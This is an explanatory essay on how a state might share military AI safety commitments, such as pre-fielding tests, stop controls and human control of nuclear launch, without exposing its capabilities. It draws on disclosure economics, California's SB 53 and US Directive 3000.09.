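# Can a state share AI safety commitments it would adopt unilaterally without revealing military capabilities?

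## The question and the terms it needs

A military AI safety commitment is a rule that a state sets for the artificial intelligence its armed forces use. The rule may require them to test a system before fielding it, to keep a way of switching it off, or to leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people. Some states would follow such a rule whether or not any rival did the same, which makes it a *unilateral commitment*. Deciding what to tell a rival about the commitment is difficult, because describing how an army keeps its AI safe also partly describes the AI.

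States are guarded about their safety practices, even though sharing them would seem at first to do no harm. A secret weapon loses value when the enemy learns of it, but a test that stops a state's drones from firing on its own troops works just as well if the enemy knows about it. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reports how delegates from a range of countries scored possible steps at a UN workshop in May 2024, from 1 (not acceptable) to 4 (highly acceptable). Sharing good practice in AI testing scored 3.5, and paying to train other countries' reviewers scored 3.3. Publishing even high-level information about how a state checks the legality of its AI weapons scored 3.0. Puscas suggests that states "may be less inclined to share information over their own processes". The gap is small and the sample was one workshop, so this is only weak evidence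 of such reluctance.

One likely reason for the reluctance is that safety talks inform the other side. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' argument that such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Officials in Beijing can presumably follow the same reasoning. Sharing safety practices may also help a rival even if it exposes nothing. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that a rival who learns to test AI well may go on to field AI that works better.

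### Why adopt a rule alone, and why tell anyone

The plainest reason for a state to adopt a safety commitment unilaterally is to prevent accidents. Machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from data, can do well in a laboratory and fail badly when conditions change, and militaries often lack data on the rare events that matter most, such as a nuclear attack. *Test and evaluation*, the trials a system must pass before a military fields it, catches some of these failures early. It also produces better weapons, which is why CNAS regards rigorous testing as part of building a superior force. Testing delays fielding, which seems a minor drawback in peacetime but may not in wartime.

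Governments also want their forces to obey them. An autonomous drone out of radio contact cannot receive an order to stop, so leaders who agree to a ceasefire might be unable to carry it out. Requiring that operators be able to switch the drone off helps, at least while it is in contact. A rule that reserves certain decisions for named people works roughly like *permissive action links*, the coded locks that block unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

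None of these benefits depends on what a rival does or knows. Testing before fielding, for example, helps a state even in complete secrecy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a different kind of commitment, a promise that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. The paper argues that this promise would also serve American interests, by making a preventive attack on the United States less likely. It therefore achieves little unless rivals hear the promise and at least partly believe it.

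The rules a state would adopt unilaterally vary from state to state. A government that fears losing its whole leadership in a first strike may want automatic nuclear retaliation, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that purpose. Such a government would be making a concession to others if it agreed to keep launch under human control. CNAS notes that a government that already wants people in charge would welcome a way to check what others do, but would not need one before adopting the rule.

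Why say anything, then? Fear of accidental war is probably the best reason. When an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country's government has to guess whether the other side's leaders meant it. If it knows that its rival tests such systems and can stop them, it has less cause to expect accidents in the first place. (The same knowledge cuts the other way once something has happened: the better tested the system, the more a stray shot looks like an order.)

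A state may also hope that its rival will copy the rule, since badly tested AI endangers everyone near it, and a government that believes its rival is testing carefully has less reason to rush its own systems into service. Or it may want its commitment to lead to legally binding measures. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda, which Puscas quotes, described voluntary openness as a possible baseline for such measures.

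### What there is to hide

Five kinds of fact about military AI are worth keeping from a rival.

- **Which systems exist.** A navy that does not know its enemy has software for finding submarines takes no steps against it.
- **How well they perform.** This covers how often a system finds what it is looking for, and how often it is wrong.
- **Where they fail.** Fog, snow or a certain pattern of camouflage may defeat a system, and an enemy who knows which has instructions for hiding from it.
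- **How fast they act.** The time from detecting a target to striking it is the time the target has to move.
- **How commanders use them.** An enemy would like to know where the systems operate, who approves their output, and what they do when they lose contact.

Software makes such facts harder to observe. Analysts can count tanks in a satellite photograph, but they can't tell a drone's error rate by looking at it. CNAS warns that governments could find it harder to judge one another's strength as military power moves into software, though it allows that AI used for intelligence work could have the opposite effect. Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a rival that underestimates a force may start a conflict that better information would have prevented.

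### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose a state adopts a *targeting rule* for AI systems that search images and signals and propose targets to a person. Under the rule, every such system must pass a fixed test before the army fields it, its operator must be able to stop it, and it must have no part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The state can tell a rival about this rule at five levels of increasing detail. The state and the figures below are invented.

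| Level | What the state tells | The targeting rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Its aim | "We field only AI that we trust, and people stay in charge of it." |
| Rule | What its forces must and must not do | "No AI system that nominates targets enters service until it passes a fixed test. Its operator can stop it. It has no part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons." |
| Procedure | How its forces carry out the rule, and who answers for it | "An independent test centre runs 2,000 trials and fails any system that gets more than a set share wrong. The stop control cancels all pending nominations. Only the defence minister can grant a waiver. Launch orders travel on a network with no connection to targeting systems." |
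| Result | What happened when they did so | "Nine systems took the test last year and six passed. Operators used the stop control 140 times in exercises, and it failed twice. Our auditors found no connection to the launch network." |
| Evidence | Material that lets an outsider check the result | Test logs and images, the software itself, a seat for the rival's officers at the next trial, wiring plans of the launch network |

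An outsider can recognise a breach of a rule more easily than a breach of a principle. A state that promises to field only tested AI has broken its word if an untested system is found in service, but it is much harder to say what would break a promise to field only AI it trusts. The other important distinction is between a result and the evidence for it. A rival must take the state's word for everything up to and including the result, but it can examine the evidence.

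A state can disclose different parts of one rule at different levels, and more detail does not always mean more danger. Our invented state might describe its launch procedure in full and say only that its targeting test exists. Real policy already works somewhat like this. CNAS observes that the United States promotes strict legal reviews of new weapons but does not share the reviews of specific weapons. CNAS proposes treating AI testing the same way, by publishing details of the process and withholding the technical capabilities. Even within the procedure level, it distinguishes between describing which offices do what, which reveals little, and describing methods that an adversary could use to run better tests. In later work, CNAS (2024) recommended that governments also share lessons from developing and deploying military AI, which could come close to sharing results if the lessons are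 specific enough.

### Declarations, confidence-building measures and arms control

A state chooses the form of a disclosure separately from its level. A *declaration* is a state's statement of what it does or will do, made without asking for anything in return. CNAS gives the example of a country announcing that its autonomous ships will return fire if anyone fires on them.

A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary, non-binding step that makes a state's conduct easier for a rival to understand, without limiting the state's weapons. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to tell one another about major military activities. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was an earlier measure of this kind. A state can take such a step alone, so the category overlaps with declarations. Puscas counts published national strategies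 for military AI as early examples. She also notes that "voluntary" understates the pressure to continue, since other states have reacted sternly when a state abruptly dropped a long-standing practice of reporting on itself.

An *arms-control agreement* goes further, since the parties agree to limit or give up certain weapons, features of weapons or uses of them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, make the same distinction. They write that confidence-building measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, while arms control does so through agreed limits and reductions. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the US–China AI dialogue of 2026 is a confidence-building measure because it restrains neither country's AI and has no means of enforcement or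 verification. The distinction can blur. The Vienna Document of 1999, a European confidence-building agreement, restricted how many very large exercises a state could hold in three years, though it did not limit how many tanks a state could have.

If the state's defence minister reads the targeting rule out at a press conference, that is a declaration. If the ministry sends the rival its current test procedure every January and invites questions, that is a confidence-building measure. If the two governments sign a treaty that bars both from fielding an untested targeting system, that is an arms-control agreement, and it binds the state to do what it would have done anyway.

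Two more terms describe how others find out whether a state keeps its word. *Monitoring* is gathering information, either by a rival's own means, such as satellites and intercepted signals, or with the monitored state's help, as in site visits. *Verification* is the judgment drawn from that information. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile and permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons coming from each missile. Taking that reading was monitoring, and concluding from it that a missile was of the permitted type was verification.

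With AI, finding a facility is less help in working out what happens inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that even after a data centre has been found, it is a large leap to knowing what its computers are doing. A rival could photograph the invented state's test range every day and still not know whether a system that failed on Tuesday went into service on Friday. Closer inspection would answer that question but would probably reveal other things as well. This is the *transparency–security trade-off*, in which information that proves compliance may also help a rival in a conflict.

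### Three questions that people run together

People who debate sharing safety rules tend to treat three questions as one: whether a state can announce a commitment without revealing military capabilities, whether a rival will believe it, and whether the state can prove it without revealing those capabilities. As a result, a defence ministry that fears foreign inspectors may refuse to publish a principle it could have shared without harm. An advocate who has shown that publishing the principle is harmless may also wrongly assume that it will reassure a rival.

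A recent case shows the difference between stating a commitment, having it believed and proving it. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Stating this principle told rivals almost nothing about either country's forces, because the two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. Rivals have less reason to believe it, since VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI). As for proof,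 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

A dishonest government would readily make a statement that requires no sacrifice and reveals nothing, so the safest disclosures may be the least convincing. Some disbelief also has little to do with content. Jake Sullivan, national security advisor under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But belief does not always require proof. Patell and Guest define a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the state will uphold, and they argue that a rival already unsure of American capabilities and intentions may need only somewhat more confidence to hold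 back from a preventive attack. Their argument concerns a much larger promise than a testing rule, but it seems to apply here too, because a rival deciding how much to worry about another country's drones does not need certainty either.

The question about proof is largely an engineering problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce and report limits on their own use, gives the example of states that want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. Handing over a drone's software might prove this, but it would also let the rival's engineers look for conditions in which the drone fails. The study also describes a sensitive facility that wants to assure outsiders it is handling dangerous data safely without revealing its work. In both cases, the proof needs to establish one claim and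 reveal as little else as possible.

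## What a rival can infer from a safety commitment

Officials write a safety rule with particular machines in mind, so a rival's analysts can infer something about those machines from the rule. For example, an army with no drone swarms has little reason to publish instructions for recalling one. How much the analysts learn depends on the rule's wording and on what they already know.

### The targeting rule, level by level

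The invented state's targeting rule covers AI that proposes targets to a person. If the state shares only the general principle that it will field only AI it trusts, an analyst learns almost nothing, because a state with no military AI could make the same promise.

The rule itself reveals a little more. A ministry that regulates AI that nominates targets probably has such AI or expects to have it soon. If an operator can stop the system, the two must be connected by a link, which a rival may be able to jam. The ban on AI in nuclear launch implies that people have to give the order, which would interest an attacker who hoped to kill or isolate them. Most rivals will have guessed all this. They would learn much more from a rule that named a type of system, such as software for tracking submarines.

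The serious leaks begin with the procedure, because it contains numbers, conditions and exceptions. The invented state says that its test centre runs 2,000 trials but keeps the pass mark secret. If it also revealed that a system fails when more than 5% of its nominations are wrong, the rival would know that systems in service do at least roughly that well on the test. They might do much better, but a ministry usually sets a pass mark that it wants some system to meet. Even the number of trials is useful to the rival, because a system that gets through 2,000 trials without a particular failure could still have a true failure rate as high as one in 670, at the usual 95% confidence level. This tells the rival roughly how rare a weakness must be to escape the testers.

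A list of test conditions would probably do more harm than any of these numbers. If the trials must include fog, inflatable decoy tanks and jammed satellite navigation, the rival learns which failures the state's engineers fear, and it can use decoys and jamming to try to cause them. The rival may also benefit from attacking in conditions the list leaves out, such as snow.

Suppose the procedure also requires an officer to study each nomination for at least 30 seconds before approving it. A target then has at least half a minute to move, and one officer can approve no more than 120 nominations an hour. A rival that knows how many officers are on duty can estimate how many decoys it would take to swamp them. A rival could also exploit the stop control, which cancels all pending nominations, by tricking an operator into using it.

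Exceptions to a commitment show where a state expects to need freedom to act. The invented state lets its defence minister waive the test, which suggests that it might field an untested system, most likely in wartime. A written exemption for systems that defend ships against missiles would be more specific, because it would show that the state thinks a person would respond too slowly to such an attack.

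Test results reveal the size and pace of the programme. The state tested nine systems last year, so it was working on at least nine, and three of them weren't ready. The stop control failed twice in 140 uses, which puts its true failure rate between about 0.2% and 5%. That range is too wide to help an attacker much, but it would narrow with each year's figures. If the state also shares the evidence behind the results, a rival can see some capabilities directly instead of inferring them. The test images would show which vehicles the army has trained its software to find and how sharp its cameras are.

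A rival can also compare successive editions of a test procedure. If the ministry shares one every January and the maximum error rate for passing falls from 10% to 5% to 2%, the rival can infer that the ministry's systems are improving. If fog disappears from the list of test conditions, the engineers may have made the systems work in fog or given up trying. A new chapter on underwater vehicles strongly suggests that the state is working on them.

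### How far one disclosure shifts an estimate

Analysts rarely go from ignorance to certainty because of one document. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far they should move. It starts from the odds that the state has a given system and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the disclosure would be with the system and without it:

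odds after = odds before × (chance of publication with the system ÷ chance of publication without it)

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has an autonomous swarm, a group of drones that coordinate their own attack. The state then publishes a rule for aborting swarm attacks. If 80% of states with swarms would publish such a rule, and 10% of states without them would too, perhaps because they are planning ahead or bluffing, the likelihood ratio is 8. The rival's odds rise from 3:7 to 24:7, which raises its estimate to about 77%.

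Now suppose the state instead publishes a general rule that operators must be able to abort any autonomous attack. This rule would also cover a swarm. If 80% of states with swarms and 70% of those without would publish it, the likelihood ratio is only 8/7. The odds that the state has a swarm become 24 to 49, so the rival's estimate rises only slightly, from 30% to about 33%.

| Type of rule | Rival's estimate if the state publishes it | Rival's estimate if the state does not |
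|---|---|---|
| Swarm-specific abort rule | 77% | 9% |
| General abort rule | 33% | 22% |

In the economics paper *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) defines good and bad news by likelihood ratios and calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth. A state that wants to share a commitment and keep its forces secret should look for wording that is close to neutral about those forces, as general wording usually is.

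A general rule can avoid revealing that a state has a drone swarm, but only by being vague. A worried neighbour wants to know whether the state can call back a swarm after launching it. The rule doesn't specify whether the operator has to reach every drone or only one, or what happens to drones that are out of radio range. The neighbour also can't tell from the rule whether the ministry has considered these problems.

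A state can publish specific swarm rules and reveal less about its capabilities if states without swarms publish them too. If 80% of those states did, the same share as among states with swarms, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the rule would reveal nothing about who has swarms. A template that many states adopted would have this effect. So would a ministry's known habit of writing rules for weapons it doesn't own, although officials may resist regulating drones they don't have.

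The damage also depends on how sure the rival already was. A rival that was 95% sure the swarm existed would become only about 99% sure, so a state that has flown its swarm at an air show loses little by publishing detailed rules for it. The hard cases are systems that the rival suspects exist but is far from sure about.

These percentages don't come from data, and a real analyst has no survey of states that own swarms to consult. But officials can compare the two wordings without one, because they can judge fairly well whether a state without the system would plausibly have said the same thing.

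### Why saying nothing also informs

As the table shows, a state also reveals something by staying silent. If the rival expected most states with swarms to adopt a swarm-specific rule, the absence of one lowers its estimate that the state has a swarm from 30% to about 9%. That helps a state hide a secret swarm. But silence about safety can also make a state look careless, and economists have an argument that a rival should assume a silent state is as careless as possible.

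The argument is called *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Milgrom's example is a salesman with data about his product. He can withhold data but can't falsify them, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising. If communicating costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, the buyer assumes that whatever is missing is very bad, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

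Suppose four states have tested their stop controls, which work 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, and each wants its rivals to think its AI is safe. Rivals know the four figures but not which state has which. If all four states keep quiet, rivals can only assume the average, 80%, for each. The states at 95% and 85% therefore gain by publishing. The two silent states then have an average of 70%, so the state at 75% publishes too, and rivals can infer that the last state's controls work 65% of the time.

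The chain of disclosures stops when publishing harms the discloser. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Zhu (2015) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a manager publishes information only if it is better than a certain threshold, because publishing is costly. A state that publishes its test results helps its rival's forces. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing 12 points of reputation. The state at 95% still publishes. The other three now average 75%, so the state at 85% would gain 10 points by publishing but lose 12. It stays silent, and so do the two below it.

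Even a fairly careful state may stay silent about its AI safety commitments because publishing them would reveal too much about its military capabilities. A secretive ministry can give this reason to anyone who treats its silence as an admission of guilt, but only if the disclosure really would reveal a lot. Refusing to publish failure rates is much easier to excuse than refusing to say that you test AI before fielding it. A state that won't say even that much deserves some suspicion, since the announcement reveals almost nothing.

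Unravelling also requires that the seller can't lie and that the buyer knows the seller has the data. Milgrom's salesman meets both conditions, but armed forces may not. A ministry can invent a test result that no foreigner can check. A rival also may not know whether the state ever ran the test, in which case the state's silence could simply mean that it didn't.

Unlike a salesman, who always wants his product to look better, a state may want to hide its strengths. Oliker, Staerk and colleagues, writing about nuclear weapons, observe that weak countries gain nothing by revealing their weaknesses, while powerful ones hide capabilities that others might steal, copy or counter. If both keep quiet, a rival can't tell whether it is facing a weak state or a strong one.

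Some states want rivals to be unsure what weapons they have. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that refuses arms inspections so that a big power can't be sure whether it has weapons of mass destruction. This doubt partly substitutes for the weapons, which gives the small power less reason to acquire them, but it can also lead to serious mistakes. A state without swarms might refuse to discuss rules for them for the same reason, and could end up in a war because a rival believes it has them.

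### Harmless facts in combination

A ministry that clears each document separately can still give away a secret, because clues multiply. Suppose that the test centre advertises for radio engineers, the army reserves a large block of airspace, and a maker of small motors doubles its output, and that each of these is twice as likely if the state has a swarm. Any one of them raises the 30% estimate to about 46%. All three together multiply the odds by eight, which is as much as the swarm-specific rule did, and bring the rival to 77%. (This assumes that the clues are independent. If a single contract for delivery drones explains all of them, the rival is counting it three times.)

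A safety procedure can also help a rival interpret other facts. If the rival knows that every system must pass 2,000 trials, and counts 50 flights a day over the test range by satellite, it can estimate that testing will take 40 days and roughly when the system could enter service.

A similar calculation is possible for civilian AI. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) considers what companies might disclose before they train a new model. He points out that the training dates, computing power and dataset size should be in proportion to one another because of *scaling laws*, the regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance. A government can therefore use these figures to check a company's forecast of what the model will be able to do.

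If a company trains for 100 days on 100,000 chips, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Belfield considers it a benefit that reported figures can be checked against each other this way, because a mismatch would prompt further questions. A competitor could do the same calculation, and he acknowledges that companies may regard all these figures as commercially sensitive.

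AI makes this kind of inference easier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on monitoring the computers that train AI, argues that the systems used to detect a forbidden training run can also be used to draw conclusions from innocuous compliance data. Repeated summary reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power consumption, hiring and supply chains, and with satellite images, even a narrow report could become evidence of development schedules or of how fast a state can mobilise its computers. Daley adds that a state has to consider what a rival may infer later, by running better systems on stored data. The essay doesn't measure any of this, and it concerns computing records, which are more regular than safety rules. The risk of later inference still applies to safety rules, though, because a ministry can't take back a procedure it has published.

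The same trend also weakens the case for secrecy. A rival with good satellites and good software will learn many of these facts whatever the ministry publishes, and a disclosure that confirms what the rival already knows does little damage. Belfield makes this argument about the location of large computing clusters. The clusters are becoming so big that outsiders will increasingly be able to tell where major training runs take place, and satellites can often see the clusters' power supply. He would still give the full details only to trusted parties if publishing them raised the risk of an attack. A defence ministry could apply the same test by asking what a rival would learn from a document that it could not learn elsewhere.

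### What AI companies publish and withhold

AI companies already publish safety commitments and hold back the sensitive parts. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from the United States and China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. In the seventh commitment, they promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the others, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the same commitment, they should still share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. A company using the exception therefore has to weigh harm against benefit, and can't withhold information just because it might be useful to somebody.

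Belfield suggests that a company tell the public only that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and also tell its home government which of five standard security levels it has reached and how it protects its buildings, staff and computers. He sees little danger in naming the outside bodies that will test a model and saying how long they will have, since there are few such bodies and companies usually name them afterwards. He leaves open how much to disclose about training dates, computing power and datasets. A ministry could follow his advice on security by announcing that its stop controls met the required standard without describing the test.

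California has written a compromise of this kind into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

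The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe the "character and justification of the redaction", as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know, and the law exempts them from public-records requests.

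In Milgrom's model, readers who can see that something is missing expect the worst. The duty to explain redactions addresses this by giving them a reason for the gap that has nothing to do with bad results. SB 53's rule on revisions would suit an army less well. It requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and an army that did so would be explaining its own progress to the rival.

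Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows redactions on the same grounds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, but none of its main attempts had been a statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

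### Where the comparison with companies fails

A company can redact a document and still reassure the public and its regulator, because it is mostly hiding secrets from others, such as competitors and hackers. A defence ministry has to reassure the same rival from which it is hiding information. A company's home government can also read the full text and vouch for the public version. A ministry's own parliament or auditors could read everything too, but a rival has little reason to believe them.

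California's SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, protects employees who report violations, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties. This comes close to the condition in Milgrom's model that the salesman can't lie. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favorable. It describes an approach in which companies disclose and government bodies check, though it too says California needs stronger means of evaluation. Armed forces face weaker checks than either paper describes. No attorney general can fine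 a foreign army for a misleading test report, and an officer who tells a rival that the tests never happened risks a trial for espionage.

In the proceedings of a workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) argue more hopefully that safety and performance are separate, so sharing one needn't reveal the other. For example, a language model's ability to discuss nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give details of how to build a bomb is a safety measure. They argue that states could coordinate on security while restricting research that improves performance, and they note that companies are often willing to publish safety research for this reason.

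The distinction holds for some military commitments. For example, a state that says only people can order a nuclear launch reveals nothing about how well its targeting software works. The distinction does not hold for the targeting test, because the share of wrong nominations measures both how often the system endangers innocent people and how well it finds the enemy.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company's published framework doesn't have to cover what the armed forces lawfully do with its models.

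A ministry could still use an explained redaction by publishing its test procedure with the list of conditions blacked out and a note that the list would show where its systems are weak. The note would give a rival an innocent explanation for the gap, but the rival would have no way of knowing whether the list existed.

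## Military AI rules that states have already published

Several governments have published rules for military AI, and the texts show how much a ministry reveals by publishing them. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense (2012) issued the first version in November 2012 and later replaced it with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is about two dozen pages long and which anyone can download.

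### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A missile that attacks only the tank its operator chose is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself there. The directive bans neither kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that many news reports get this wrong. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, and added that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the department's policy.

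The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is close to a bare principle. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon.

Apart from a few exempt classes, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development starts. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

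At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design keeps an attack within the time and area the operator intended, and that the weapon will break off or request instructions if it cannot stay within those limits. At the second, they check that the tests accounted for what an enemy might do, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it goes wrong, and that operators have a clear procedure to switch it off. A weapon may have to repeat both reviews after a substantial change to its algorithms, intended targets or expected countermeasures.

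This reaches the procedure level of disclosure, but without the details that made the invented state's procedure dangerous. Tests have to provide "sufficient confidence", and the risk of hitting the wrong target has to fall to "acceptable levels", but there is no pass mark for either. The Department of Defense has its research office oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but publishes none of them. The definition of a failure mentions jamming, spoofing and decoys, but an enemy would try these against almost any weapon, so the list doesn't show which of them American engineers fear most.

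The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. Software that only proposes targets to a person, and is not part of a weapon, probably falls outside it, so the invented state's targeting rule has no exact counterpart in the directive. The directive requires tests of weapons that contain AI but leaves the methods to other guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

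In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so on paper even an urgently needed weapon must still be tested. Congress has tightened the waiver rules through a provision of the 2026 defence act, whose text appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committees must also receive a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. American legislators should therefore receive results from a process that foreign readers can see only in outline, much as California's emergency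 office receives risk summaries that the public does not.

The Pentagon's directive on how it would approve lethal autonomous weapons has been public for more than thirteen years. Yet as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior defence officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons or is developing them. Foreign intelligence services may know by other means, but the directive would be little help to them.

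The 2023 text may no longer be current. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, which put the deadline in early September. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, described the new version as still to come. The secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, but a rival might not see the text until later.

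### What Washington has withdrawn or held back

In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security to accompany a broader order, National Security Memorandum 25. Unlike the directive, the framework prohibited some uses of AI outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. They could not rely on it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

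Prohibitions like these told a rival very little. An analyst could infer from the one on casualty estimates that the United States used software to make such estimates or expected to, which would not have been surprising, but could not learn how good the software was.

The framework was almost certainly rescinded after less than two years. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance attached to the 2024 memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* also describes the new memorandum as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions.

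NSPM-11 offers mainly principles in their place. The AI that national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and "controllability" means that someone can monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". The memorandum calls for testing, and for standard test methods within 120 days, but at "appropriate classification levels" and with publication only "where appropriate". Sensitive matters go into a classified annex. Readers in Beijing therefore can't tell whether the administration has abolished a given rule or moved it into the annex, and one should worry them much more than the other.

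The Pentagon has also become less open about how its forces choose targets. In April 2026 it approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters saw the new text, which anticipates a shift from today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

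Keeping such a document secret can be justified, since an enemy would very much like to know how commanders use a system. But the new chapter was also less reassuring than the Pentagon's public position. Asked about it, an official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Outsiders have trouble telling whether a government is using secrecy to protect its soldiers or to avoid an awkward question.

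Some results have come out anyway through Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO report published on 14 October. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets, about whether the projects followed six principles in a 2021 memo. Most had taken at least first steps. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

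These are actual results, and unflattering ones, but an enemy would find them hard to use in a war because "four of ten" doesn't identify which four or what is wrong with them. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, so the survey is a poor guide to what American forces have in the field. It does show that the level at which a state publishes a rule is little indication of whether anyone follows it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles were in a memo and not in a binding instruction.

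### Texts that many states sign

The previous examples are rules that one government wrote for itself, but the US State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in November 2023, is open to other states to endorse. The Congressional Research Service reports that 58 had done so by late November 2024. China and Russia were not among them. The declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states accept that they should review the legality of new systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train the people who use the systems, test the systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch them off. They also agree to release "appropriate information" about how they do this, so each state decides how much to disclose.

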